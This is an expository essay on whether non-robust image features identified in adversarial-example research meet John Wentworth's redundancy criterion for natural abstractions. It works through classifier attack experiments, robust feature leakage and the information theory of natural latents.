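# Do non-robust image features meet the redundancy criterion for natural abstractions?

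## Background: fragile image features and shared concepts

A non-robust feature is a pattern in an image that helps a computer program work out what the image shows, but a change too small for people to notice can reverse it. The idea comes from research on the mistakes of image-recognition software. A natural abstraction is a summary of some part of the world that many different learners, human or artificial, would come to use because of how the world is structured. This idea comes from attempts to explain why separate minds end up with the same concepts. John Wentworth, who has done the most to develop the theory of natural abstractions, holds that shared concepts rest on information that an observer can recover from many separate places in a system. The question here is whether non-robust features carry that kind of information.

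### Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "ostrich". The program receives the picture as a list of numbers, usually three colour values for each pixel, so a 224-by-224-pixel picture becomes a list of 150,528 numbers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) writes a classifier as a function f from lists of m numbers to the labels 1 to k.

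Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass a picture through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps to compute a probability for each label. The label with the highest probability is the network's answer. Training uses labelled pictures to adjust the weights little by little to reduce the loss, a penalty that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

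This procedure does not specify which properties of an image the network should rely on. In the technical sense, a feature is any function that turns an image into a number. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a function that captures how "furry" an image is. Training for accuracy favours features that predict the label, so a tail or a pair of ears has no advantage over a faint regularity in the pixels that predicts the label equally well.

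An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term. They took a picture x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that makes the classifier's output f(x + r) equal l while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. For every network and picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see and produced an error. They had expected a network that recognises objects well to tolerate tiny changes to a picture, since these do not turn one object into another.

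The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then changed each number in the picture by 0.007, in whichever direction raised the network's loss. That is about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of ordinary image files. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Given the pattern of changes alone, GoogLeNet answered "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern does not resemble a gibbon even by the network's classification.

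Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of these small changes to the way they add up. Suppose a classifier computed a single weighted sum of its n input numbers, with weights of average size w. Moving every number by ε in the direction that raises the sum would increase it by ε × w × n. With ε = 0.007 and n = 150,528, the increase is about 1,054 times the size of a typical weight. If the direction of each change were random instead, most of the changes would cancel out, and with weights of equal size the sum would typically move by only about 2.7 times that size. An adversary's changes can therefore be as small as faint noise and still have a much larger effect, because they all push the sum the same way. Real networks are not single weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply.

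Szegedy and colleagues found that many of the altered pictures also misled networks with a different number of layers, and networks trained on an entirely separate set of pictures. This suggests that the errors are not just quirks of a particular network. Researchers call this effect transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred methods for altering pictures on one network so as to mislead others, including others of quite different design. How often the altered pictures mislead other networks depends heavily on the method and on the pair of networks.

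Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to the images themselves. They argue that image datasets contain real patterns, called non-robust features, that predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. Networks trained on similar images learn similar patterns, so a change that reverses one network's evidence tends to reverse another's. Other explanations exist, but this one bears most directly on the question of shared concepts because, on this account, the fragile patterns exist in the world for learners to find.

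### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction discards most of the detail in a system and keeps what is useful for prediction. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's work, Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner give the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction of movement, but not the motion of each hair, because those small effects become unpredictable noise by the time they reach the mouse. The same holds for other observers at a distance, whatever their goals, so there is some reason to expect them to track the same few quantities.

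That expectation could fail, because two learners can make identical predictions while using quite different internal variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace this difficulty to the philosopher W. V. Quine. They still think learners normally converge, since people understand one another's words and neural networks contain a good deal of internal structure that people can interpret.

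In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth described the natural abstraction hypothesis as three claims: many kinds of minds in our world will converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones humans use, and they mostly come from information that stays relevant at a distance. He supported the idea with the way babies learn the word "apple". There are so many possible rules for dividing one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples that finding the right one by brute force would take, by his rough count, 2 to the power of a million labelled examples. Since a baby needs only one or two, Wentworth concludes that it must already have some sense of which groupings are candidates for a word, which natural abstractions would supply.

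Lang, Chan and Jenner divide the natural abstraction hypothesis in two. The Universality Hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is that natural abstractions are functions of redundantly encoded information, which is information available from many different parts of a system. The first can be tested by comparing what different systems learn, but testing the second also requires looking at the data, because it describes what they learn in terms of the statistics of the world. Either could be true without the other. Lang, Chan and Jenner call the evidence from neural networks for the Universality Hypothesis "more mixed" than the general argument would suggest. Vision networks often develop similar internal circuits, but some features appear in one network and not in another.

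*Abstractions as Redundant Information* (Wentworth, 2022) illustrates redundancy with a spinning gear. Averaging the velocities of the atoms in any small patch of the gear largely cancels their individual jitter and leaves the patch's motion around the axle. Dividing that speed by the patch's distance from the axle gives the gear's rotation speed. Another patch gives nearly the same answer, so someone who lost the measurements from the first could still recover the speed from the second. But most of a single atom's velocity is jitter, which leaves no trace in a patch on the far side of the gear, and if the measurement of that velocity is lost, nothing elsewhere will restore it.

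The patch has to be large enough for the jitter to cancel, so even this textbook case depends on how one divides the system. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell describe a photograph of a bicycle in which any one of several small patches is enough to tell the bicycle's colour.

The theory holds that a natural abstraction must be a function of redundant information, but this condition is not sufficient. A gear's rotation speed and temperature can both be determined from any patch of the gear, and so can an arbitrary mixture of the two, such as the speed plus three times the temperature. Lang, Chan and Jenner note that such mixtures do not count as natural. The condition still rules out a great deal, because the theory also holds that most information in the world is not redundant, like the velocity of a single atom.

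### Measuring shared information in bits

To measure redundancy, we need to measure how much we can learn about one thing from another. Information theory gives us a way to do this, and we can explain its terms with a coin.

The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. If the variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

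A fair coin has two outcomes, each with probability ½, so its entropy is exactly 1 bit. This means one yes-or-no question is enough to learn how it landed. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero because it always lands heads.

Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the reduction that knowing Y brings:

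I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Wentworth's essay gives the example of a fair coin and a slip of paper that records how it fell. If the record is always right, reading it removes all uncertainty about the coin, so the conditional entropy is 0 and the mutual information is the full 1 bit. If the record is wrong one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If the paper records an unrelated toss, the full bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 0.

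The uncertainty that remains after consulting several sources can depend on whether they are read separately or together. Suppose two people each record the same coin toss, and each errs one time in ten, independently of the other. Either record alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the toss, while the two together leave about 0.26. In a more extreme case, two separate fair coins are tossed, and the fact of interest is whether they match. Seeing one coin leaves a full bit of uncertainty, while seeing both leaves none. This information is about as far from redundant as possible, because neither coin provides any of it alone.

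The gear fits the same scheme if we round speeds to a fixed precision so that their entropies are finite. The conditional entropy of the rotation speed is close to zero given the atoms in any one sufficiently large patch. Conditioning on a distant patch, however, barely reduces the entropy of a single atom's velocity.

### The question, and why it matters to the hypothesis

If each image is cut into parts, such as square patches, a non-robust feature's redundancy over those parts depends on how many bits of uncertainty about its value remain for someone who sees only one part. A looser standard lets the viewer see all the parts except one.

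A feature is a function of the image, so the whole image always determines its value, whether the information is in every patch, in a single patch, or only in the combination of patches, as with the matching coins. Predicting the feature from the whole image therefore can't show whether it is redundant. Showing that each patch helps predict the label isn't enough either. An ear in one patch and a tail in another are both evidence of a cat, so any feature that tracks the label will be partly predictable from each of them. A good test has to separate what the patches share about the feature from what they share only because they come from a picture of a cat.

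Fragile features bear on the natural abstraction hypothesis because they seem to fit one half of the Universality Hypothesis and conflict with the other. Ilyas and colleagues expect any two models to learn similar fragile features, as the hypothesis predicts. But they also describe these features as "incomprehensible to humans", whereas Wentworth expects the shared abstractions to be largely the human ones. Two papers from 2023 qualify these observations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* finds that non-robust features that work well in training with labels are of little use in several forms of training without them, so only a narrow range of learners may share them. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* reports that averaging the perturbations from several networks brings out shapes that people can recognise.

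If fragile features are redundant, then some patterns that people do not appear to use also meet the redundancy criterion, and something else must distinguish human concepts. If fragile features are not redundant, the criterion separates them from human concepts, much as Wentworth would hope, but we would still need to explain why so many networks learn them.

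## What a non-robust feature is

### Usefulness and robust usefulness

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for a task with two labels, such as truck (y = +1) and frog (y = −1). They write a feature's value on an image x as f(x). To make features comparable, they shift and scale each one so that its mean over all images is 0 and its variance is 1.

The usefulness of a feature is its correlation with the label:

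E[y·f(x)],

where E stands for the average over labelled images. The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature's sign agrees with the label and negative when it does not. Suppose trucks and frogs are equally common. A feature that equals +1 on every truck and −1 on every frog has a usefulness of 1, the highest possible value. If it has the right sign on only three images in four, its usefulness is 0.5. A feature unrelated to the label has a usefulness of 0.

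Usefulness is an average, so a useful feature can still point to the wrong label on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test images on which standard networks do worse than networks trained to resist attack, and links the difference to non-robust features.

Robust usefulness is the same average under attack:

E[ inf y·f(x + δ) ], with δ in Δ.

Here Δ is the set of permitted perturbations, and "inf" is the lowest value any of them can produce. The formula describes an adversary who knows each image's label and chooses, separately for each image, the perturbation that pushes the feature furthest in the wrong direction. Δ usually contains every perturbation up to some length ε, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, Ilyas and colleagues set ε to 0.5,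 with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 pixel values, changes each by about 0.009, or a little over two steps on the 256-step brightness scale.

A feature is robust if its robust usefulness is above zero. It is non-robust if it is useful on unaltered images but its robust usefulness is below zero. Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.5. If the adversary can lower this by at most 0.2, the feature's robust usefulness is 0.3 and it is robust. If the adversary can lower it by 0.8, the robust usefulness is −0.3, which means that under attack the feature points to the wrong label more strongly than to the right one. A feature can therefore be robust for one ε and non-robust for a larger one. The formula does not depend on whether a person could see or name the pattern. Human perception affects only the choice of Δ, which is meant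 to contain changes that people would not notice.

On this account, a classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of its features. In a neural network, the features are the outputs of the second-to-last layer. Standard training rewards a feature only for its usefulness. At each step, adversarial training perturbs the training images to raise the network's loss, then updates the network's weights on the perturbed images. This discourages reliance on non-robust features.

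### Training sets that separate the two kinds of feature

The definitions alone do not guarantee that ordinary photographs contain useful non-robust features. To check whether they do, Ilyas and colleagues built altered training sets, trained new networks on them, and tested those networks on the original test images.

Ilyas and colleagues built the robust dataset using an adversarially trained network. For each training image x with label y, they drew another training image at random, regardless of class, and altered it over 1,000 small steps until the network's second-to-last layer gave nearly the same output for it as for x. They added the altered image to the new training set with the label y. Every feature the robust network uses should then have about the same value as it had for x. All other features should come from the random image and so be unrelated to y, provided that the alteration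 leaves them unchanged. They had no way to enforce this condition and state it as an assumption.

They built the non-robust dataset the same way, but from a network with standard training. The resulting images mostly look like the random starting images, so their labels appear wrong to a person.

These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
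|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust dataset | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust dataset thus seemed to give a partly robust network, so Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability to attack comes at least partly from the data.

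Their most striking result comes from two relabelled datasets. For each image, they picked a target class t, perturbed the image slightly (within ε = 0.5) until a standard network classified it as t, and stored the perturbed image with the label t. A photograph of a dog might therefore be labelled "ship" while still looking like a dog. In the random-label dataset, the target is a random class. In the shifted-label dataset, it is the next class in the list, so every image of class 3 is labelled 4.

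Networks trained on the random-label dataset classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing gives 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, fish and insect, the figure was 87.9%. The shifted-label dataset gave 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. A network that learned only what people see in the training images would be of no use on the original test images. In the random-label dataset, the perturbations were the only intended link between image and label. In the shifted-label dataset, the visible content also predicts the label, but only by a rule that fails on the original test images. Ilyas and colleagues therefore inferred that the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in unaltered images and predict their classes.

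A network can learn from the perturbations even when its design differs from that of the network used to make them, which suggests that it isn't simply recovering the old network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make shifted-label images, then trained five architectures on them, including VGG-16, Inception-v3 and DenseNet. All five reached test accuracies between roughly 25% and 50%. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. We would expect this if the architectures differ in how readily they learn the ResNet-50's fragile features.

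### Robust feature leakage

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) proposes another explanation for part of this success. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature but can still nudge it. In the random-label dataset, the nudges always go towards the new label, so a network might learn from faint traces of robust features.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the mechanism with a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label. If an attack can then move the feature by 0.1 towards each image's new label, it creates a correlation of 0.1. A network that picks up this correlation will learn that positive values mean "cat", and this rule is always right on unaltered images. High test accuracy can therefore come from a very weak signal in the training set.

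To measure the effect, Goh took ten linear features from a robust classifier for CIFAR-10. Linear features are weighted sums of the pixel values, so their robustness can be proved. Goh then trained a linear classifier on the random-label dataset using only these features, and it classified 23.5% of the original test images correctly. Goh compares this with an accuracy of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result; the corresponding CIFAR-10 figure in the paper is 63.3%. Using that figure, the robust features account for 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above the 10% expected from guessing, or about a quarter. This is a lower bound, because nonlinear robust features could leak as well.

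The shifted-label dataset prevents this. Its images keep robust features that strongly indicate their original class, but each is labeled as the next class. A network that relied on robust features would learn to predict the class after the correct one, so it would get the original test images wrong. Goh's ten features gave only 6.81% accuracy with this dataset, worse than guessing, and Goh accepts that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the shifted-label dataset partly with leakage in mind.

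Two further tests by Ilyas and colleagues support the view that the network trained on shifted labels relied on non-robust features. First, they scored it on a test set with the same shift, where a network relying on robust features would do well. It got 16.2%, compared with 43.7% on the true labels. They then rebuilt the shifted-label dataset using perturbations from an adversarially trained network, which should contain few non-robust features. A network trained on this version got 65.5% on the shifted labels and 5.8% on the true ones. The shifted-label dataset is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the random-label dataset, even though it gave lower accuracy.

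Leakage matters more where the signal is weak. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied single patterns that mislead a network when added to many different images. A random-label dataset built with such patterns gave only 26.5% accuracy on ten classes drawn from ImageNet. They adapted Goh's method and found that a linear classifier on the features of a robust network could reach 22.3%, nearly the whole effect. But the features of a standard network gave 36.9%, and a shifted-label version still gave 19.1%, so leakage cannot explain the whole effect even for these weak signals.

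### What later work has revised

Later experiments support some of the results that Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019 much better than others. The relabelling effect has held up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions of the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and obtained 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted labels. The second figure is ten points below the original but still more than three times chance.

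Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-label experiment on five collections of medical images. Their networks reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Because the targets were random, leakage may account for some of this. When the researchers blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast, accuracy fell to only slightly above chance on most collections. In medical images, at least, non-robust features seem vulnerable to ordinary damage as well as to adversarial changes.

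The robust dataset has fared worse. Attacks usually follow the gradient, the direction of pixel changes that raises the loss fastest. If the gradient is close to zero, the attack stalls and the network looks more robust than it is. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, found that networks trained on the robust dataset have gradients close to zero and fail against attacks that get around this problem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* objects that this retest left out the usual random cropping and flipping of training images, which can change the result considerably. But its own retest also found only limited robustness under a stronger set of attacks.

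Crawford and colleagues trained a network on the robust dataset. It kept 42.2% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. To find the cause, they checked whether the successful attacks also changed the combined output of four other networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights. At 8/255, most of the attacks did. Crawford and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks altered patterns in the data that all these networks had learned, and conclude that the "robust" dataset still contains non-robust features.

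They suggest that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, so a dataset that preserves robust features also preserves the non-robust ones they contain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already reported this entanglement in standard networks, where at least some non-robust features indicate the same patterns in the data as robust features do. The relabelling experiments show that useful non-robust features exist, but no one has yet cleanly divided a photograph into robust and non-robust parts. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) also showed that not every adversarial example involves a useful feature, by constructing some that do not.

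### Two ways to be useful and fragile

For linear features, the effect of an attack has an exact formula, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives in a few lines. Shift the pixel values so that each has a mean of zero, and let a be a list of weights, one for each pixel value. The feature is the weighted sum aᵀx divided by its standard deviation over all images, which Goh writes as ‖a‖_Σ:

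f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖_Σ.

Because f is linear, a perturbation δ adds the same amount to it whatever the image:

y·f(x + δ) = y·f(x) + y·aᵀδ / ‖a‖_Σ.

The adversary wants to make the last term as negative as possible. For every permitted δ the opposite perturbation −δ is also permitted, so the label makes no difference to how far the adversary can go. The lowest reachable value of y·aᵀδ is −ε‖a‖\*, where ‖a‖\* is the largest value of aᵀδ for a perturbation of size 1. Averaging over images gives

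robust usefulness = E[y·f(x)] − ε·‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ.

The first term is the correlation with the label, and the second is how much an attack can reduce it. If perturbation size is measured by ordinary length, ‖a‖\* is the length of a. The ratio is then 1/s, where s is the standard deviation of the images along the direction a, and the second term is ε/s. So a feature is fragile when natural images vary little in its direction, because even a small perturbation is large compared with the normal variation.

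Two features that both have a usefulness of 0.3 predict the label equally well before an attack. If images vary along the first feature with a standard deviation of 5, an attack with ε = 0.5 lowers its usefulness from 0.3 to 0.2, so it is robust. If they vary along the second with a standard deviation of 1, the same attack lowers its usefulness to −0.2, so it is non-robust.

Goh used the principal directions of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs as features, and plotted the usefulness of each against its robustness. The high-frequency directions were less robust and less useful. No single direction was clearly both useful and non-robust, but Goh found two ways to construct such a feature by combining directions.

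One way to construct a useful but non-robust feature is to add up many weak ones. Suppose 100 features are uncorrelated with one another, each has a usefulness of only 0.05, and images vary along each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their sum has 100 times the covariance with the label but only 10 times the standard deviation of a single feature, so after rescaling its usefulness is 0.5. An attack with ε = 0.5 reduces the usefulness of the rescaled sum by 1, the same amount as for each weak feature, which leaves the sum with a robust usefulness of −0.5. Goh considers this construction closest in spirit to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

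The other way is to mix a robust feature with a useless one. Suppose the robust feature has a usefulness of 0.6 and images vary along it with a standard deviation of 10. Mix it in equal parts with an uncorrelated, useless feature whose standard deviation is 0.5. After rescaling, the mixture has a usefulness of about 0.42. An attack with ε = 0.5 lowers this by about 0.71, almost entirely through the useless feature, leaving a robust usefulness of about −0.28. The mixture is therefore a useful, non-robust feature by the definition, although all its information about the label comes from a robust one.

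This difference affects any test of redundancy. The predictive information in a sum of weak signals is itself fragile. In a contaminated feature, the redundancy a test detects might come entirely from the robust ingredient, and researchers could wrongly attribute it to the fragile pattern.

Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows contamination, but argue that their experiments rule it out as an explanation. If all of a standard network's fragile features were contaminated, the perturbations in the shifted-label dataset would reverse only the useless ingredient. The robust ingredient would still point to the original class, and a network trained on these images would learn to associate it with the wrong label. Such a network could not have reached 43.7% accuracy on the original test set, as the real one did. So not all of the fragile features can be contaminated, though some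 could be. Goh says that finding a concise definition to separate the two cases is an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agree that the field needs a more precise framework.

### Where the information lies

A better definition of that kind would still not specify where in the image a feature's information is. Usefulness and robust usefulness both treat an image as one long list of numbers, regardless of which pixels are neighbours.

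If we move the pixels of every image in a dataset to new positions, using the same rearrangement each time, and adjust each feature to read the pixels from their new places, every feature keeps its value on every image and every perturbation keeps its size. Usefulness and robust usefulness therefore don't change. But each square patch now holds different pixels. If a signal originally appeared once on the left of the image and again on the right, the rearrangement could put both copies in the same patch. Losing one patch could then remove both copies, whereas before the rearrangement the signal could always be recovered from the other copy.

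Some experiments show that a perturbation's position affects a network's response. Park and colleagues shifted perturbations across the individual images they were made for. After a shift of more than eight pixels, the perturbations produced the intended wrong label no more often than chance. The response evidently depends on how the perturbation lines up with the image, but this could be true whether the signal sits in one patch or repeats in every patch.

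## What the redundancy criterion requires

Redundancy, unlike usefulness, is a relation between a feature and particular parts of the data. Wentworth and Lorell start from data already divided into parts, X₁ to Xₙ, which could be patches of an image, chunks of a gas or batches of coin flips. They then consider a latent, Λ, which is a variable that is not observed directly but has a definite statistical relation to the parts. A feature is an especially simple latent, because the whole image determines its value. A latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

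### Mediation and redundancy

Mediation means that the parts are independent of one another for someone who knows Λ:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

If the parts are rolls of a die with an unknown bias, the bias mediates between them. Early rolls help predict later ones only because they give evidence about the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows it. Real cases satisfy the condition only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits. With two parts, the error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information each part still gives about the other once we know Λ.

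Redundancy means that each part alone is enough to determine Λ, up to a small error ε:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.

This must hold for every part, so the least informative part determines the error. If ε is 0.1 bits, the best guess at Λ from any one part is wrong at most 5% of the time.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly satisfies both conditions for large, well-separated chunks of the gas. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in any chunk, and once you know the temperature, the molecules in one chunk give almost no further information about those in another.

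A latent can easily satisfy one condition without the other. In the background section's example, two people record the same coin toss, each erring one time in ten. If their records are the parts, the toss itself mediates perfectly because the two errors are independent, but either record leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. A constant latent is perfectly redundant because there is nothing to find out about it, but it explains none of the 0.32 bits that the records share. A copy of the first record mediates perfectly, but the second record leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about it. Constants and copies are available for any data, as Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen point out in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, so satisfying one condition alone may mean very little.

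### Strong and weak redundancy

The condition above is strong redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser one, weak redundancy, which requires only that we can still determine the latent after losing any one part:

H(Λ | all parts except Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.

With two parts, the conditions are the same. With more than two, the strong condition implies the weak one, but the weak one doesn't imply the strong one. For example, after 1,000 rolls of a die, any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of its bias as the full set, but a single roll gives hardly any information about it. In one numerical test on normally distributed variables, the same latent had an error of about 0.03 bits under the weak condition and 2.14 bits under the strong one.

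Weak redundancy can hold even when no two parts share any information. Suppose we toss two fair coins, write each result on its own slip of paper, and write on a third slip whether the coins match. Any two slips determine both results, so the pair of results is weakly redundant with no error. Yet each slip alone leaves one of the two bits unknown, and no single slip helps predict another.

Wentworth and Lorell moved to the strong condition mainly because it gives better guarantees. Under the weak condition, the errors their theorems allow grow with the number of parts, so a guarantee for hundreds of patches could be too loose to use. The theorems need the strong condition to hold over only two patches, even when there are hundreds, as Wentworth explains in the comments on the forum version of the paper.

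### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any latent M that mediates between the parts determines any latent R that is redundant over them.

In the exact case, we can calculate R from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone because R is redundant, and the two results always agree. Once we fix the value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent because M mediates between them, so the two results are independent too. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary, since any variation in one would help to predict the other. So R has only one possible value for each value of M.

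With errors, the same reasoning gives a bound. Suppose the mediation error is ε_med and each part leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R. For someone who knows M, the uncertainty about R is at most what X₁ could resolve plus the ε_red that X₁ leaves open. X₁ could resolve at most ε_med + ε_red, because X₂ already determines R to within ε_red and, given M, shares only ε_med bits with X₁. Adding these up gives

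H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same parts must determine each other, so they contain the same information.

The theorem implies that if a non-robust image feature were strongly redundant over two patches, any model that fully explained what those patches have in common would contain the feature's value, even if the model's user had never noticed the pattern.

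### Why guaranteed translation needs redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to ask when two agents can be sure of understanding each other. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, but the two latents may be quite different. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses.

The theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's if hers is redundant, meaning that she can calculate it from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Both requirements are necessary because of the latents Bob could choose. He could use X₁ itself, which is allowed because X₂ adds no information about X₁ for someone who already knows X₁. Alice would then have to be able to calculate her latent from X₁ alone. Bob could equally use X₂, so she must also be able to calculate it from X₂ alone.

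Alice's latent also has to mediate for the guarantee to be useful. A constant always translates perfectly, because it is a function of any variable, but it carries no information.

This guarantee covers the worst case, including learners that use a raw patch of pixels as their concept of what two patches share, though few would. A feature that fails the redundancy test may still translate well between two networks that have both learned it, and non-robust features often seem to do so between similar networks. But agreement on predictions doesn't guarantee this translation, so something else, such as similar training, would have to explain it. The guarantee also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the data in the same way.

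### Coins and dice

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are the parts, and the majority side in the first batch is the candidate redundant latent.

The first batch determines this majority exactly. The second nearly does, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty. A thousand flips determine the coin's bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is significantly uncertain only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then close to one bit, so a rough estimate of the average is 0.06 bits.

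The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator and ε_med is 0. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch contributes no error, so counting the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound to 0.058 bits.

The majority is highly redundant, but it isn't a natural latent. If most flips in the first batch are heads, the bias might be 0.55 or 0.95, and the exact count in that batch still helps predict the count in the next. By a standard approximation for large samples, the two batches share about 3 bits of information beyond the majority. A feature can likewise be redundant over the patches of an image while explaining only a little of the information they share.

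In the die example, Wentworth and Lorell suggest grouping the same rolls into two parts, the first 500 and the last 500, instead of treating each roll as a part. Each half is enough for a good estimate of the bias, so we can use the strong condition. The bound also becomes much tighter, because there are two parts instead of a thousand.

The grouping does not remove all of the error, however. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) shows that the second half of the rolls adds about half a bit of information about the exact bias, no matter how many rolls there are. This is because the second half doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate, and halving the variance adds half a bit. More rolls make each estimate more precise, but they also make it possible to estimate finer digits of the bias, and the estimates from the two halves differ in the last of these digits.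 A coarser latent, such as the bias rounded to one decimal place, would be easier to recover from either half but would explain less of what the halves share.

### Why the conditions have to be approximate

If we set ε to zero, almost nothing in noisy data is redundant. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates redundancy and mediation to two older measures from information theory. Gács–Körner common information (1973) is the entropy of the largest variable that two people can each calculate with certainty from their own data, so it describes exact redundancy. Wyner common information (1975) describes exact mediation, because it is the smallest amount of information that makes the two sets of data independent.

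Suppose Alice sees a fair coin toss and Bob sees a copy that is replaced by a fresh toss 1% of the time. Their observations still share 0.955 bits of mutual information, but their Gács–Körner common information falls from 1 bit to 0, because neither can be certain what the other saw. Bob's copy leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about Alice's toss, so under the approximate condition the toss is still redundant for any ε above that.

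There is also a limit to how small the two errors can be together. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates this limit for pairs of normally distributed variables. At a correlation of 0.9, the larger error is at least 0.18 bits, and this minimum rises to about 0.21 bits as the correlation approaches 1. If the variables are identical, both errors can be zero. Image patches aren't normally distributed, so these figures don't apply to them directly. But the figures suggest that requiring near-zero error on both conditions could rule out latents that are as natural as noisy data allow.

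### The older definition: repeated resampling

Before Wentworth and Lorell settled on these conditions, Wentworth defined redundancy through a process in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. He starts with one value for each part, discards the value of a randomly chosen part, and draws a new one from that part's distribution given all the others. He repeats this many times. Whatever the final values still reveal about the original ones must have been stored in more than one place, because each part has lost its original value. Lang, Chan and Jenner quantify redundant information as the mutual information between the starting values and the values that the process eventually settles into.

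If a written record of a coin toss is always right, resampling either the toss or the record from the other restores its original value, so the full bit survives indefinitely. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each resampling introduces another chance of error. After ten resamplings, only about 0.01 bits of information about the original values remain, and after a hundred, practically none remains.

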